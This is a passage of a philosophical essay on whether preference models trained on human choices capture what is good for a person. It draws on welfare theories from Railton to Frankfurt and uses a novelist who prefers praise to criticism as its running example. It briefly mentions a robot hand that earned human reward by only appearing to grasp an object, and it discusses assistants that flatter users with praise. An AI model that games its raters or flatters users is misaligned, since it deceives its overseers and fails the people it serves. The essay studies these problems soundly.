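The things a preference model ranks highly have to pass the tests. The model's scores don't have to move the novelist or matter to her in order to indicate what is good for her.

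When a preference model is wrong about what is good for a person, developers need to know why, because the repairs differ. They may have relied on a false theory of the good, in which case even a perfect record of the person's preferences would mislead them. Or the theory and the data may be fine, but the model may have learned a quirk, such as favouring long answers because the chosen ones happened to be long. More or better training data could fix the quirk, but it wouldn't correct a false theory.

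The fault may also lie in the attitudes the data records. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow a distinction from psychological testing between a construct, which is what a tester wants to measure, and the indicator she uses to measure it. An annotator's click is an indicator, and there may be no preference behind it. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people gave almost random answers to some political questions when interviewers asked them again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a real preference to stay much the same over time and across rewordings, to predict what the person does, and to be consistent with her related attitudes.

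They looked for such consistency in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Harm is one of the harder things to judge, and they accept that many simpler comparisons reflect stable preferences. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developers meant "supportive", would pass a consistency test. The novelist would pass too if she kept picking praise at the same rate for years, which would show that she has a preference, but not that satisfying it is good for her.

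How many of the tests the recorded preferences themselves must pass depends on what developers claim about them. A preference that fails a test is a problem for the constitutive claim, that a person's preferences determine what is good for them. Under the evidential claim, that preferences are evidence of what is good for a person, a preference that fails can still be useful, just as a fever helps a doctor diagnose an illness.

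### A criterion for alignment targets

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin proposes a way to assess a whole measure at once. He starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that AI agents should learn what individual people value and base their objectives on it, then asks which kind of valuing they should learn. People choose things, want them, believe them to be good and take pleasure in them, and their brains may also assign values to actions without their awareness. These kinds of valuing can all conflict with one another.

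His criterion is that a set of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on a measure built from them would be good for her. The criterion doesn't require every good life to score highly, so a system that followed a measure satisfying it might still steer a person out of one good life and into another. It is also hard to apply to preference models, because they score single responses rather than lives. Their scores have no natural zero, so "highly" can only mean higher than the alternatives. One can still ask what the novelist's life would be like if an assistant always gave her the top-scoring response.

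Butlin uses two rough checks to judge whether a high-scoring life would be good. One is to imagine the life and see what it lacks from a list of objective goods, which he summarises from the philosopher Guy Fletcher. The list includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship and virtue, along with a group he calls perfectionist: knowledge, achievement, the development of abilities, rational activity, and excellence in play, work and agency.

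People who aren't objective list theorists can also find this useful. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow and that most people accept some core elements. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that the goods favoured by different theories often support one another, as when virtues help people reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness.

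The other check is Nozick's experience machine, which could give the novelist pleasure without achievement. Butlin is wary of any target that would give high scores to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. The check identifies measures that count only how a life feels from the inside, and many people care about more than that. Most parents would rather worry needlessly about a safe child than feel content about one in danger. The check can't decide between the remaining theories, though. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats the machine as an argument for either desire theories or objective lists. An assistant that always praised the novelist would have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because she would feel she was writing well whether or not she was.

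### Human reward functions as a target

Butlin applies the checks to a person's reward function instead of her choices. In reinforcement learning theory, a reward function defines the best behaviour and also describes the feedback an agent gets from its environment. Butlin builds on the second role, defining a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. This is different from the "reward model" that engineers fit to people's comparisons. Food, sex and some social interactions have positive value in a normal human reward function, and injury and illness have negative value. Ice cream, books and particular friendships are not rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them. What they learn depends on their circumstances, but all of it builds on the reward function, so the function seems a more fundamental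 target than people's choices.

A high-reward life could be good in important ways. It would include plenty of food and little physical suffering, as well as good relationships if high social reward requires real friends and family. Happiness would presumably follow. The perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing. But psychologists have argued that people are motivated to learn, explore, play and achieve goals for their own sake, and this may be partly because progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also include knowledge and growing abilities, and perhaps achievement and excellence.

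Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. In the standard theory, the agent receives its reward signal from outside. Animals receive no such signal from the world, so their brains have to work out how rewarding something is from what they see or taste. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, therefore compares the theory's "agent" to a homunculus inside the mind. On that view, stimulating a person's brain in the right way would give them a high-reward life even if they had no friends.

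The relationship between pleasure and reward is uncertain as well. If pleasure is reward, then any very pleasant life is a high-reward life, including one on the experience machine. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward, this doesn't follow.

People may not have the kind of reward function an AI would need to learn. Researchers widely accept that humans learn values through several systems. If these systems use different reward functions, a person has no single function for an AI to learn. If reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice, people may not have reward functions at all.

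If that last doubt is correct, there is nothing to measure. The problem of brain stimulation is closer to the one preference models face. When people rewarded a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, they were responding to what they saw, and a measure built on their responses would give the highest score to a grasp that only looked real.

A target that passed both of Butlin's checks might still not satisfy Sumner, because the novelist could be happy, knowledgeable and successful as a lawyer, with real friends and no experience machine, and never write the book she cares about most.

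## Must what is good for a person be able to move them?

Suppose the novelist had become a lawyer who took no pleasure in her cases, saw no point in them and carried on only for the salary. Many philosophers find it absurd to say that practising law would still have been good for her in itself. To explain why, they usually quote a passage from Peter Railton's 1986 essay "Facts and Values". Fanciullo notes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that there are too many citations of it to reasonably list.

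### Railton's requirement

Railton writes that anything good in itself for someone must have "a connection" with something that he would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", provided that he was rational and aware. He calls a conception of someone's good without any such connection "intolerably alienated".

In this wording, "a connection" need not be a desire for the thing itself, and "in some degree" allows the attraction to be slight. The clause about being rational and aware means that a person's indifference to something counts against its being good for them only if they would still be indifferent without their confusion or ignorance. If a critical letter bores the novelist because she has misread it, her boredom doesn't show that the letter isn't good for her.

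Connie Rosati defended the requirement at length in a 1996 article, "Internalism and the Good for a Person". She understands motivation broadly, to include liking something, being glad of it or caring about it. This makes sense because much of what is good for people comes about without their effort. Someone can be glad of a friend's recovery, for example, without having done anything to bring it about.

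The simplest version of the requirement, the motivation test, is that something can be good for a person only if she could care about it. Rosati thinks this is too weak, because it would allow things that a person could care about only after a lobotomy. Requiring that a person could care about it without any marked change in her present condition is too strict, since that condition may be the problem. A compromise is to ask what she would want for herself in better conditions, but someone has to specify which conditions are better, since few people would defer to a version of themselves whom a cult had indoctrinated.

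Rosati's solution is two-tier internalism. Something, X, can be good for a person only if there are conditions C such that:

1. in C, she would care about X for her actual self, thinking as someone about to take her actual self's place; and
2. in ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want for herself in C.

Ordinary optimal conditions require only that a person be awake, sober, calm and rational, and not overlook readily available information. The second tier rules out the cult, because a person thinking calmly wouldn't care what her indoctrinated self wanted. It also allows that something she currently dislikes could be good for her. Suppose that if the novelist had already revised a book in response to harsh comments, she would want her present self to get some. If she cares today about what that more experienced self would want, harsh criticism meets the test,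 even if she dislikes the idea of it.

### Rosati's five arguments

In *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (2009), Sarch reconstructs and rejects five arguments that Rosati gives for some version of the requirement. He published a later version of this critique as *Internalism about a person's good* (2011).

One argument for requiring that a person's good be able to move her is that someone who sincerely thinks a thing is good for her normally has some inclination towards it. Rosati suggests that the requirement explains this inclination, since it limits a person's good to things that can matter to her. Sarch replies that people are often wrong about what is good for them, and that their mistaken beliefs motivate them too. The requirement does not explain this, because it limits only what is really good for a person, not what she believes to be good.

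Rosati also argues that value exists only because there are creatures that the world can affect. She concludes that being good for someone must be a matter of motivation, unless it is a peculiar property that no observation could detect. Sarch points out that salami would not exist without creatures that make sausages, yet being salami has nothing to do with motivation. A person's good might be a natural property, such as the exercise of capacities characteristic of her species, and still fail to attract her.

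The argument from evidence is that no one could justify to a woman the claim that something is good for her if she could not care about it under any conditions. Sarch thinks "justify" has two meanings here. If it means convincing her, failing to convince her doesn't make the claim false. If it means having evidence that the claim is true, saying that no evidence could exist assumes that what is good for a person must be able to move them, instead of arguing for it.

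Rosati takes another argument from David Velleman, based on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Other things being equal, a person ought to care about what is good for her, so she must be able to. Sarch answers with the example of Jack, who promises his girlfriend that he will care more about opera. The promise gives him some obligation to do so, even though he can't. Reading "ought" as what a person ought to do all things considered doesn't save the argument, because she may have weightier reasons not to care about some part of her good. Reading it as what she ought to do for her own sake doesn't save it either, since people who concentrate on being happy often end up less happy.

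Sarch considers the argument from autonomy the most likely to succeed. The argument is that a creature's good must suit its nature, and persons by nature govern themselves. Something can play a part in a person's self-government only if she can care about it. Sarch's counterexample is Mark, who loves torturing small animals and whom neither therapy nor drugs can change. Sarch says that losing this taste would be good for Mark, though it would hardly suit his nature. This reply is less convincing than his others, because Rosati is talking about the nature that Mark shares with every self-governing person, while the counterexample depends on Mark's own peculiar tastes. Much of the benefit to Mark would also come from staying out of trouble with his neighbours, which is good only as a means.

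Even if all five arguments fail, the requirement could still be true. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, accepts a version of it without arguing for it directly. She thinks philosophers' intuitions about it differ, and that those who find the requirement compelling seldom find the supposed counterexamples compelling.

### Can any theory of well-being satisfy the two-tier version?

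Sarch also objects that two-tier internalism is incompatible with every substantive theory of well-being. He begins with an easy case, the theory that money is the only thing good for a person. Siddhartha doesn't care about money and wouldn't care about it under any conditions he respects as a guide to what is good for him. If two-tier internalism is true, money isn't good for Siddhartha, so the money theory is false.

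The same reasoning works against hedonism. Sarch borrows the case of Stoicus from the philosopher Fred Feldman. After much reflection, Stoicus decides that he never wants to feel sensory pleasure again. He is intelligent, calm and rational, and no further information would change his mind. Pleasure therefore fails the two-tier requirement for him, while hedonism implies that it is good for everyone. Hedonism conflicts with the requirement if even one such person is possible. Stoicus Jr., who wants none of his desires satisfied, raises a similar problem for desire theories.

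As Sarch acknowledges, some desire theorists would object that he has misread their theory. On their view, if Stoicus Jr. wants tea, the tea itself is what is good for him, and he wants it. Fanciullo notes that a theory of this kind can satisfy a similar requirement if desiring something is a way of valuing it. To satisfy the two-tier version, Stoicus Jr. would also have to want the tea for himself in conditions C. A desire theorist could ensure this by counting only the desires he would have in those conditions. Sarch's three cases damage hedonism and some desire theories, but they don't show that no theory could satisfy the requirement.

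### Good that a person already has

Hawkins thinks the requirement applies only to good already realised in a person's life. Her example is Samia, who writes for a newspaper. Writing gives Samia no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and seems to her to have no value beyond paying the bills. Hawkins can't imagine being convinced that writing is good in itself for Samia now.

On Hawkins's version, if something is good for a person at a given time and she is aware of it, she must respond positively to it then or have a lasting positive attitude towards it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she known. Pleasant sensations, emotions and favourable judgments can all count as positive responses. So hedonists have an answer to Stoicus, because Hawkins thinks people involuntarily welcome pleasure while they feel it, even if they disapprove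 of it on reflection.

Possible future good is different because it may not move the person it would be good for. Maria has the talent to become an excellent writer and would thrive as one, but the first years are excruciating. Persevering is good for her only as a means, so it can be good for her even if she doesn't enjoy it or want to do it. Martha is an artist with recurring depression. A drug would relieve it and make room for healthy relationships and other kinds of success, but it would also make her less creative. Hawkins supposes that Martha's best possible life is one on the drug. Martha could know every fact about that life and still feel no pull towards it, particularly if she can't identify with the person she would become.

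Some philosophers object that this leaves out the severely depressed. Hawkins accepts that, on her view, if a man can't respond positively to anything, his family's love is not good in itself for him at the moment. His family still has good reason to get him treated, because treatment could give him a life with many goods in it. She thinks that part of what makes depression so bad is that it cuts people off from what they value.

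Fanciullo loosens the requirement in a different way. In the usual version, which he takes from Dale Dorsey's *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?*, something is good for a person only if she values that very thing. Infants, cats and dogs probably can't value anything in this sense, yet an infant's happiness is surely good for it. Fanciullo also imagines someone who constantly enjoys a lifetime of eating, dancing and playing but never values the enjoyment. On the usual version, that life could be no better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion.

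He therefore requires only affective engagement, some positive feeling in connection with the good. His example of someone without it is Ann, who has a tedious job, a manipulative family and a religion that only shames her. Nothing associated with any of them attracts her, so a theory on which they are still good for her really would be alienating. But the looser the connection, the less the requirement rules out. If the novelist hated her legal cases but loved having lunch with her colleagues, a defender of this version would have to decide whether that counted as engagement with the law.

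### The objective list theorist's answer

Fanciullo thinks objective list theorists should accept this requirement too. Most of them reject any requirement of this kind, so Hawkins doesn't consider it damning that their theories fail hers. They can say that what Henry learns about insects is good for him, and that his indifference to it is a misfortune. If Sarch is right about Stoicus, they can add that hedonists also have to say that some people benefit from things they don't want.

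This answer has an implication that the philosopher Shelly Kagan calls "unappealing": someone with all the right goods in her life could be extremely well off while being utterly miserable. Kagan considers a hybrid theory in which goods benefit a person only if she enjoys them. Hurka (2019) discusses several such theories, which rely on G.E. Moore's principle that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. For example, knowledge without enjoyment and enjoyment of something worthless might each be worth nothing to a person, while enjoying knowledge might be worth a great deal. Hurka argues that these theories combine two objective elements, not an objective and a subjective one. Even if he is right, an enjoyment condition answers the charge of alienation, because it means that nothing benefits a person unless she responds to it positively.

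### Choice without attraction

A preference model learns from choices. Whatever a person chose was able to move her in one sense, but in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) explains why that sense isn't the one that matters to what is good for her. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a country walk after a morning's work. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance, and Gosling goes with a sinking heart to keep the man company. Gosling says that he didn't want to make the visit at all. Yet he was free to go for his walk, so in some sense he must have wanted the visit more.

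Heathwood concludes that "want" has two senses. One is behavioural desire, a disposition to act to get something, and its strength depends on which things the person would choose over others. The other is genuine attraction, which is finding something appealing, or viewing the prospect of it with pleasure or enthusiasm. People can freely do things that don't attract them at all.

Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being. Suppose you crave the last slice of pizza but let a friend have it, and never regret doing so. You got the outcome you most wanted in the behavioural sense, but you acted against your own interest. Similarly, a smoker who spends a month fighting constant cravings does what he most wants, in the same sense, at every moment, but he has a terrible month. In a third case, from Warren Quinn, a man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off,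 which does him no good.

Heathwood also thinks that Railton's words "attractive" and "engage" refer to genuine attraction. If so, the motivation test needs evidence of attraction, but a comparison records only which response the person chose. Suppose that praise appealed to the novelist all ten times, but that twice she forced herself to choose criticism because she thought she should. Her record would still be eight choices to two, and the model would still score praise 1.39 higher than criticism, as it would if criticism had appealed to her those two times.

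The size of the gap doesn't measure attraction either. If 99 out of 100 people prefer a response without a spelling mistake to an otherwise identical response with one, the gap is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, more than three times the novelist's, though few of the 99 are enthusiastic about the spelling. The gap reflects how reliably people choose one thing over another, and people can choose very reliably on the basis of things they barely care about. Heathwood remarks that economists like the behavioural sense partly because choices make it measurable, but that is no evidence that it is the right sense for a theory of well-being.

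When paid annotators make the choices, the data show at most what moves the annotators, not the user. They may not show even that. An annotator who picks the answer that best fits her instructions is in much the same position as Gosling on his visit, and she may find neither answer appealing.

A comparison also produces a winner when the reader cares about neither option. Because the scores have no natural zero, the reader may be completely indifferent even to the response with the highest score for a prompt.

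### Asking afterwards

Hawkins points out a familiar problem for desire theories, which is that someone can want a thing, get it, and then see no value in it. Philosophers who disagree about much else treat such cases as counterexamples, which Hawkins takes as a sign that they implicitly accept her requirement. To test whether a response meets this requirement, developers could ask people afterwards, for example, whether they enjoyed it or whether it held their interest. The rating scale would need a zero for people who felt nothing either way. Developers could also ask people whether they picked a response because it appealed to them or because they thought they ought to, though people won't always know.

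The right time to ask depends on the good in question. If it is the pleasure of reading comments, the novelist's immediate choice is reasonable evidence, because she has just read both sets. If it is the interest of revising a chapter, she can't report on it until she has done some revising. Suppose she rates praise 2 and criticism −2 when she reads them, on a scale from −3 to 3. A month later, after working with both, she rates praise 0 and criticism 2. Her original choices would not reflect this change.

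Low ratings are harder to interpret. Maria would report misery for years before reaching a career that suited her, and a depressed user might rate everything zero. If developers counted such ratings as evidence that a course of action was bad for someone, they would be applying a requirement about present good to future good.

High ratings also don't establish that something is good for a person, because passing the motivation test is at most necessary for that. The novelist would truthfully rate praise highly, but criticism can pass the test too, so an assistant can't use the test to choose between them. Her enjoyment of praise also doesn't show how much praise matters to her compared with finishing a good book.

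## Does preference data show what a person most values?

Comparing praise with the book requires an account of what it means for something to matter to a person. One such account is the values-based theory of well-being, according to which people fare well by having values and knowingly realising them through their own efforts. The philosophers Valerie Tiberius and Daniel Haybron helped to develop the theory. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley, 2013) sets it out in detail and then revises it in reply to objections.

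### What it takes to value something

Valuing begins with a favourable attitude, such as wanting, enjoying, loving or admiring. For the attitude to amount to valuing, Raibley requires that the person:

- holds it stably, and for the thing's own sake;
- identifies with it, which means taking it to represent who she is and who she wants to be;
- lets it shape her feelings and her decisions;
- treats it as justifying what she does; and
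- understands well enough what the thing is.

The novelist's attitude to her book meets all these conditions. She has wanted to write it for years, she is miserable when a chapter fails, and she cites the book as her reason for turning down other work. Her taste for praise is just as real, but she wouldn't offer it as a reason for anything and would rather not have it.

She doesn't have to believe that the book is objectively worthwhile, and that belief wouldn't be enough. Plenty of people sincerely agree that rainforests are worth protecting but never do anything about it. Some philosophers think that identifying with a desire means wanting to have that desire, but Raibley also requires the person to be wholehearted, with no conflicting attitude towards the same thing at any level.

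### Strength and importance

Whenever someone realises a value, she benefits in proportion to how important it is to her at the time. Whenever she fails, she loses by the same measure. If $I(v)$ is the importance of a value $v$, then her well-being over a period is roughly

$$W \approx \sum_{\text{realised}} I(v) \;-\; \sum_{\text{frustrated}} I(v).$$

The formula is rough because many supporters of the theory also count pain and anxiety as bad in themselves. A bigger gap is how to weight values. Raibley thinks a value's importance depends on the intensity of the attitude and on how stably the person identifies with it, but he offers no full theory of weighting and mentions doubts that anyone could provide one.

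Even without exact weights, the importance of a desire differs from its strength. The philosopher Richard Kraut imagines someone whose urge to knock down icicles may, for a minute or two, be stronger than anything he feels about his work or his family. If every satisfied desire counted by its strength, knocking down icicles could do him as much good as succeeding at what he cares about most. Similarly, a compulsive hand-washer feels an intense desire to wash many times a day and nearly always satisfies it. A theory that counts desires by strength implies that each wash benefits her greatly at the time, even if the habit ruins her life overall. The values-based theory implies that washing benefits her little or not at all, because she doesn't identify with the desire.

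A desire theorist could reply with Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to do something and finding it attractive. This answers the case of a hand-washer who finds nothing appealing in washing, but not another of Raibley's examples, an enraged driver who longs to take revenge on the car in front, because he may find the revenge thoroughly attractive.

Preference data has a similar problem. A model fitted to the hand-washer's choices would score washing far above almost anything else she could do, because she chooses it so regularly.

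### Counting choices and weighing values

A hypothetical example shows how far the two measures can diverge. In one year, the novelist uses her assistant 100 times, and each time it offers her a choice between praise and criticism. In 95 of these exchanges, only her enjoyment of the reply is at stake, and she picks praise 80 times and criticism 15 times. The other five are about whether the plot works, and she picks criticism every time. Overall, she picks praise 80 times and criticism 20 times, so a model that gave one score to praise and one to criticism would put praise ahead by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, as before.

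An enjoyable reply satisfies a mere desire, which adds nothing to a person's good on the original values-based theory. Raibley came to think this too strict, since someone who fancies an apple at a market and eats it surely benefits a little. Suppose, then, that each enjoyable reply is worth 1, while finishing a good book is worth 300 to her and failing is worth −300. If her chance of success is 60% when she hears criticism of the plot and 40% when she doesn't, the book contributes 60 on average with criticism and −60 without it.

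| Assistant | Replies that match her choice | Value of enjoyable replies | Average value from the book | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always praises | 80 | 80 | −60 | 20 |
| Always criticises | 20 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Matches every choice except the five about the plot | 95 | 95 | −60 | 35 |
| Matches every choice | 100 | 95 | 60 | 155 |

She chooses praise four times as often as criticism, but when her choices are weighted by importance, an assistant that always criticises is much better for her than one that always praises. It is also better for her than an assistant that gives her what she would choose 95% of the time, because the other 5% includes the choices that determine how the book turns out.

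Constant criticism ranks above constant praise only if the book matters to her at least 163 times as much as an enjoyable reply. That seems plausible for a book someone has wanted to write for years, but we can't infer the actual ratio from her choices.

The last row of the table favors preference models, because a real one takes the prompt as input and could learn that she wants criticism when the plot is in question and praise otherwise. It can learn this only if the data includes the rare exchanges about the plot, and a random sample of ten of her 100 choices would miss all five of them 58% of the time. She also has to choose criticism in those exchanges. If she had lost her nerve and picked praise there too, her choices would not show what the book means to her.

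To look for the important cases instead of sampling at random, developers would need to know which cases those are. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about integrity. To find out whether someone values it, an interviewer has to ask about particular conflicts, such as whether to tell the truth when a lie would be kinder. Only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask about them. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so every choice of questions relies on some view of what people care about.

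### Values that reach beyond one's own life

The values-based theory may also count too much as part of a person's good. For example, it might imply that a man in the United States who wants the clear-cutting of the Brazilian rainforest to stop is better off if it does. Raibley replies that if the man never did anything about it, protecting the forest wasn't one of his values in the relevant sense, and he didn't achieve it either. If he raised money for the cause, its success does benefit him, by an amount that depends on how much he cares. This needn't make his concern selfish, because he may have acted entirely for the sake of others and still have made his own life go better.

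Self-sacrifice is harder to explain. In 1980 Mark Overvold argued that if a person's interest is whatever she most wants to do, all things considered, nobody can ever sacrifice herself. Raibley considers a 29-year-old dissident who values democratic reform above everything and joins a protest that she knows will put her in prison. Following Heathwood, he answers Overvold that her good depends on how well her values fare over her whole life. She can do what she values most today and lose much more over the following decades, most clearly if the state executes her.

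But suppose she would stop caring about anything if she stayed at home, so that protesting is best for her on balance. Raibley suggests that we might then stop calling it a sacrifice. Alternatively, protesting could be the best option available to her and still be a sacrifice, because she loses health, happiness and company. The second answer is more natural, but it works only if those things are good for her apart from their importance to her.

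Barrett (2025) offers desire theorists a different answer in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*. He points out that people want things for someone's sake. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. Barrett therefore treats a desire as a four-part relation, $D(A, x, s, t)$, in which person $A$ wants $x$ with strength $s$ for the sake of $t$. He proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake. On this view, if the dissident wants reform for the sake of her fellow citizens, getting it does not make up for prison, and her act is a real sacrifice.

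This looks circular if wanting something for my own sake just means wanting it because it is good for me. Barrett replies that we can want something for a person's sake without believing it is good for them. A parent might want a son who is flourishing as a villain to become a decent person, for the son's own sake, while believing that the change would make him worse off.

The novelist may want her book to be good without wanting this for anyone's sake, as devoted artists often seem to. Barrett allows for such desires, but on his account satisfying them does nothing for the person who has them. Finishing the book would then benefit her only to the extent that she also wanted it for herself, which is hard to accept about the thing she cares about most. His proposal also doesn't resolve the icicle case, since someone could want to knock the icicles down for his own sake, but Barrett treats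 pointless desires as a separate problem.

Preference data does not record for the sake of whom or what a person makes a choice. An annotator may pick the gentler comments for the novelist's sake or for the sake of the annotator's own pay, and the data would be the same either way.

### Values that harm the people who hold them

Some people seem to value faring badly. If someone values only his own ill-being and achieves it, then according to the theory he has realised his deepest value and is doing well, so he hasn't achieved ill-being. The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that wanting one's life to go badly isn't obviously paradoxical, so a theory that makes it paradoxical is probably wrong. Raibley accepts the paradox. He argues that because the nature of well-being isn't obvious, paradoxes about it needn't be obvious either. He adds that self-destruction seems possible because people have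 bodies, emotions and other concerns that they can wreck.

More ordinary cases are stronger evidence against the theory. Nomy Arpaly describes a woman with severe anorexia who walks away from the fridge with a sense of dignity. Her desire to stay thin may be stable and informed, and she may see it as part of who she is. If so, the theory implies that each refusal of food does her some direct good, even if the overall effect is terrible. Haybron describes Claudia, a lawyer who prefers wealth and status to happiness. She has wealth and status and regrets nothing, but she is anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed.

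These cases lead Raibley to change the theory. He now says that realising one's values matters because it is a central part, though not the only part, of functioning well as an agent. A flourishing agent is also healthy and in good spirits, so her success is not just luck. Her values are compatible with one another, fit her drives and emotions, and change in response to experience. People fare well to the extent that they resemble such an agent. The woman with anorexia is very unlike one, because she is destroying the strength she needs for her work, her friendships and everything else she cares about.

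Raibley admits that Claudia's case is harder. She manages her anxiety and keeps succeeding, so health and resilience alone don't explain what is wrong. He therefore adds harmony between a person's values and her emotions. Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias would say that a career so badly suited to Claudia's emotions isn't fully one of her values, since she is unlikely to go on identifying with it. Raibley doubts that such values are always unstable, and prefers to say that the conflict itself is bad for the person. His view of Claudia's case is more believable, but it moves his theory towards an objective list, because health and harmony now count as good for her whether or not she cares about them.

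*New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, a University of Kansas announcement, describes a 2026 chapter by Raibley and Tiberius. They hold that it is good for people to care about things without inner conflict, so that their motivation, judgment and feelings agree, and then to succeed in realising what they care about.

These cases show that people designing an assistant can't rely only on how important something is to a person. An assistant that asked the woman with anorexia what she valued, and gave her answer the weight she gave it, would help her starve.

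### Asking people what they value

If clicks don't reveal what is important to people, developers could ask them. Tiberius and Plakias, whose account Raibley discusses in his earlier paper, hold that people are doing well if they are satisfied with their lives by the standard of their own values. That suggests a survey asking people how satisfied they are by that standard. Raibley worries that answers shift when nothing important has changed. Someone who values eating well might give a lower rating after watching a television programme about Mediterranean cooking.

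Edelman and colleagues want to record the values themselves. They call for "thick" models of value, which represent values in a structured form and connect them to people's reasons, which choices alone leave out. They don't think written principles solve the problem either. An assistant told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts, and the word "helpful" does not specify which.

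Few alignment researchers have described values in a thick way. Smart and colleagues found that 3% of the papers in their review gave thick descriptions, in the related sense of describing values within the lives and cultures of the people who hold them, while 66% gave thin ones. These figures are a rough guide at best, because readers agreed on how to classify the descriptions only 53% of the time.

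The most developed attempt is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value, because it expresses something she cherishes.

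A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult question that someone might put to an AI system, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. It asks what the participant would pay attention to in choosing a reply, removes the merely practical criteria, and puts the rest on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. The interview tends to elicit values rather than slogans. One card from the abortion question was about helping the girl find people with more life experience, an aim that people on either side of the debate could share. Participants then compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that situation. One value is wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The judgments form a network called a moral graph.

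Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three questions chosen to be divisive. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not rank first. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

These results are encouraging for a method of reaching agreement. They are weaker evidence of what is good for any one person, because participants judged how a chatbot should advise other people, and the graph ranks values by wisdom, not by how important they are in a particular person's life. The researchers also left training a model on the graph to future work. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still described thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also warn that when an AI system helps people put their values into words, it becomes hard to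 tell what people would have said themselves from what they merely accepted. Their warning is about plain-text methods, but it also applies to a chatbot that writes values cards.

For the novelist, a card might read "moments when a reader would stop believing in a character". That would help an assistant choose what to criticise, but the assistant would still have to work out how often she wants criticism.

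### Patterns of choice

In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches approaches this question through a standard economics example in which Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Joe is committed to his health, meaning he believes it gives him reasons to act, feels positively about it and keeps caring about it across situations. His "values-based preferences" are the ones he expresses when he follows a plan that fits this commitment.

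Suppose Joe will face the same choice 100 times. Each time, he wants cake now and fruit on all the other occasions. If he always acts on that preference, he gets what he wants each time but ends up eating cake 100 times. Yet at every moment, even with the cake in front of him, he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake. The novelist could end up with a year of praise in the same way.

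A healthy plan can include some cake. One slice in 100 meals clearly does no harm, and DesRoches accepts that no sharp line separates healthy patterns from unhealthy ones. Joe may also do better by his own standards if he gives in to an exceptionally strong desire, provided he would be content to give in to every desire that strong. So an observer can't infer from one slice that Joe has made a mistake.

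DesRoches claims only that these preferences are evidence of what is good for a person. The idea applies only to people who have such a commitment. Their values-based preferences are also harder to infer than ordinary ones, because people often fail to act on them.

Standard preference data records a person's choices one at a time, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats each choice separately. A developer could also ask about the overall pattern. For example, the developer could ask a novelist, before she sees any comments, how many of the next 100 comments she receives should be critical. If she said 50 and then chose the critical comment 20 times, the developer would know that her choices fell 30 short of her plan, but not whether the plan or the choices were the better guide to what is good for her.

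## Can preference data show which desires a person wants to have?

When the novelist plans to take more criticism than she ends up choosing, her plan expresses a desire about her own desires. She likes praise and wants to like it less. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that the capacity for such desires sets persons apart from other animals. He was writing about free will rather than well-being, but his examples also matter for anyone trying to learn what is good for people from their choices.

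### Three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't.

Frankfurt reserves the term "second-order volition" for the stronger case of wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than his other desires, to guide what he does. He must already have that desire, at least a little, for it to do so. The novelist has one if she wants her taste for criticism to determine which comments she picks. If she only wanted to know how such a taste feels, perhaps to write a character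 who has it, she would be in the physician's position.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always struggles against it without success. The willing addict is delighted with his and would revive the craving if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may reason well about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. All three could have identical dose logs.

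Frankfurt says in a footnote that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. So the fact that an addict's wish to quit is second-order isn't evidence that quitting would be good for him, although there are usually plenty of other reasons to think it would be.

### Valuing as wanting to want

The philosopher David Lewis held that to value something is to have a second-order desire for it, meaning a desire to desire it. On this view, unwilling addicts desire the drug but don't value it, because they don't want to desire it.

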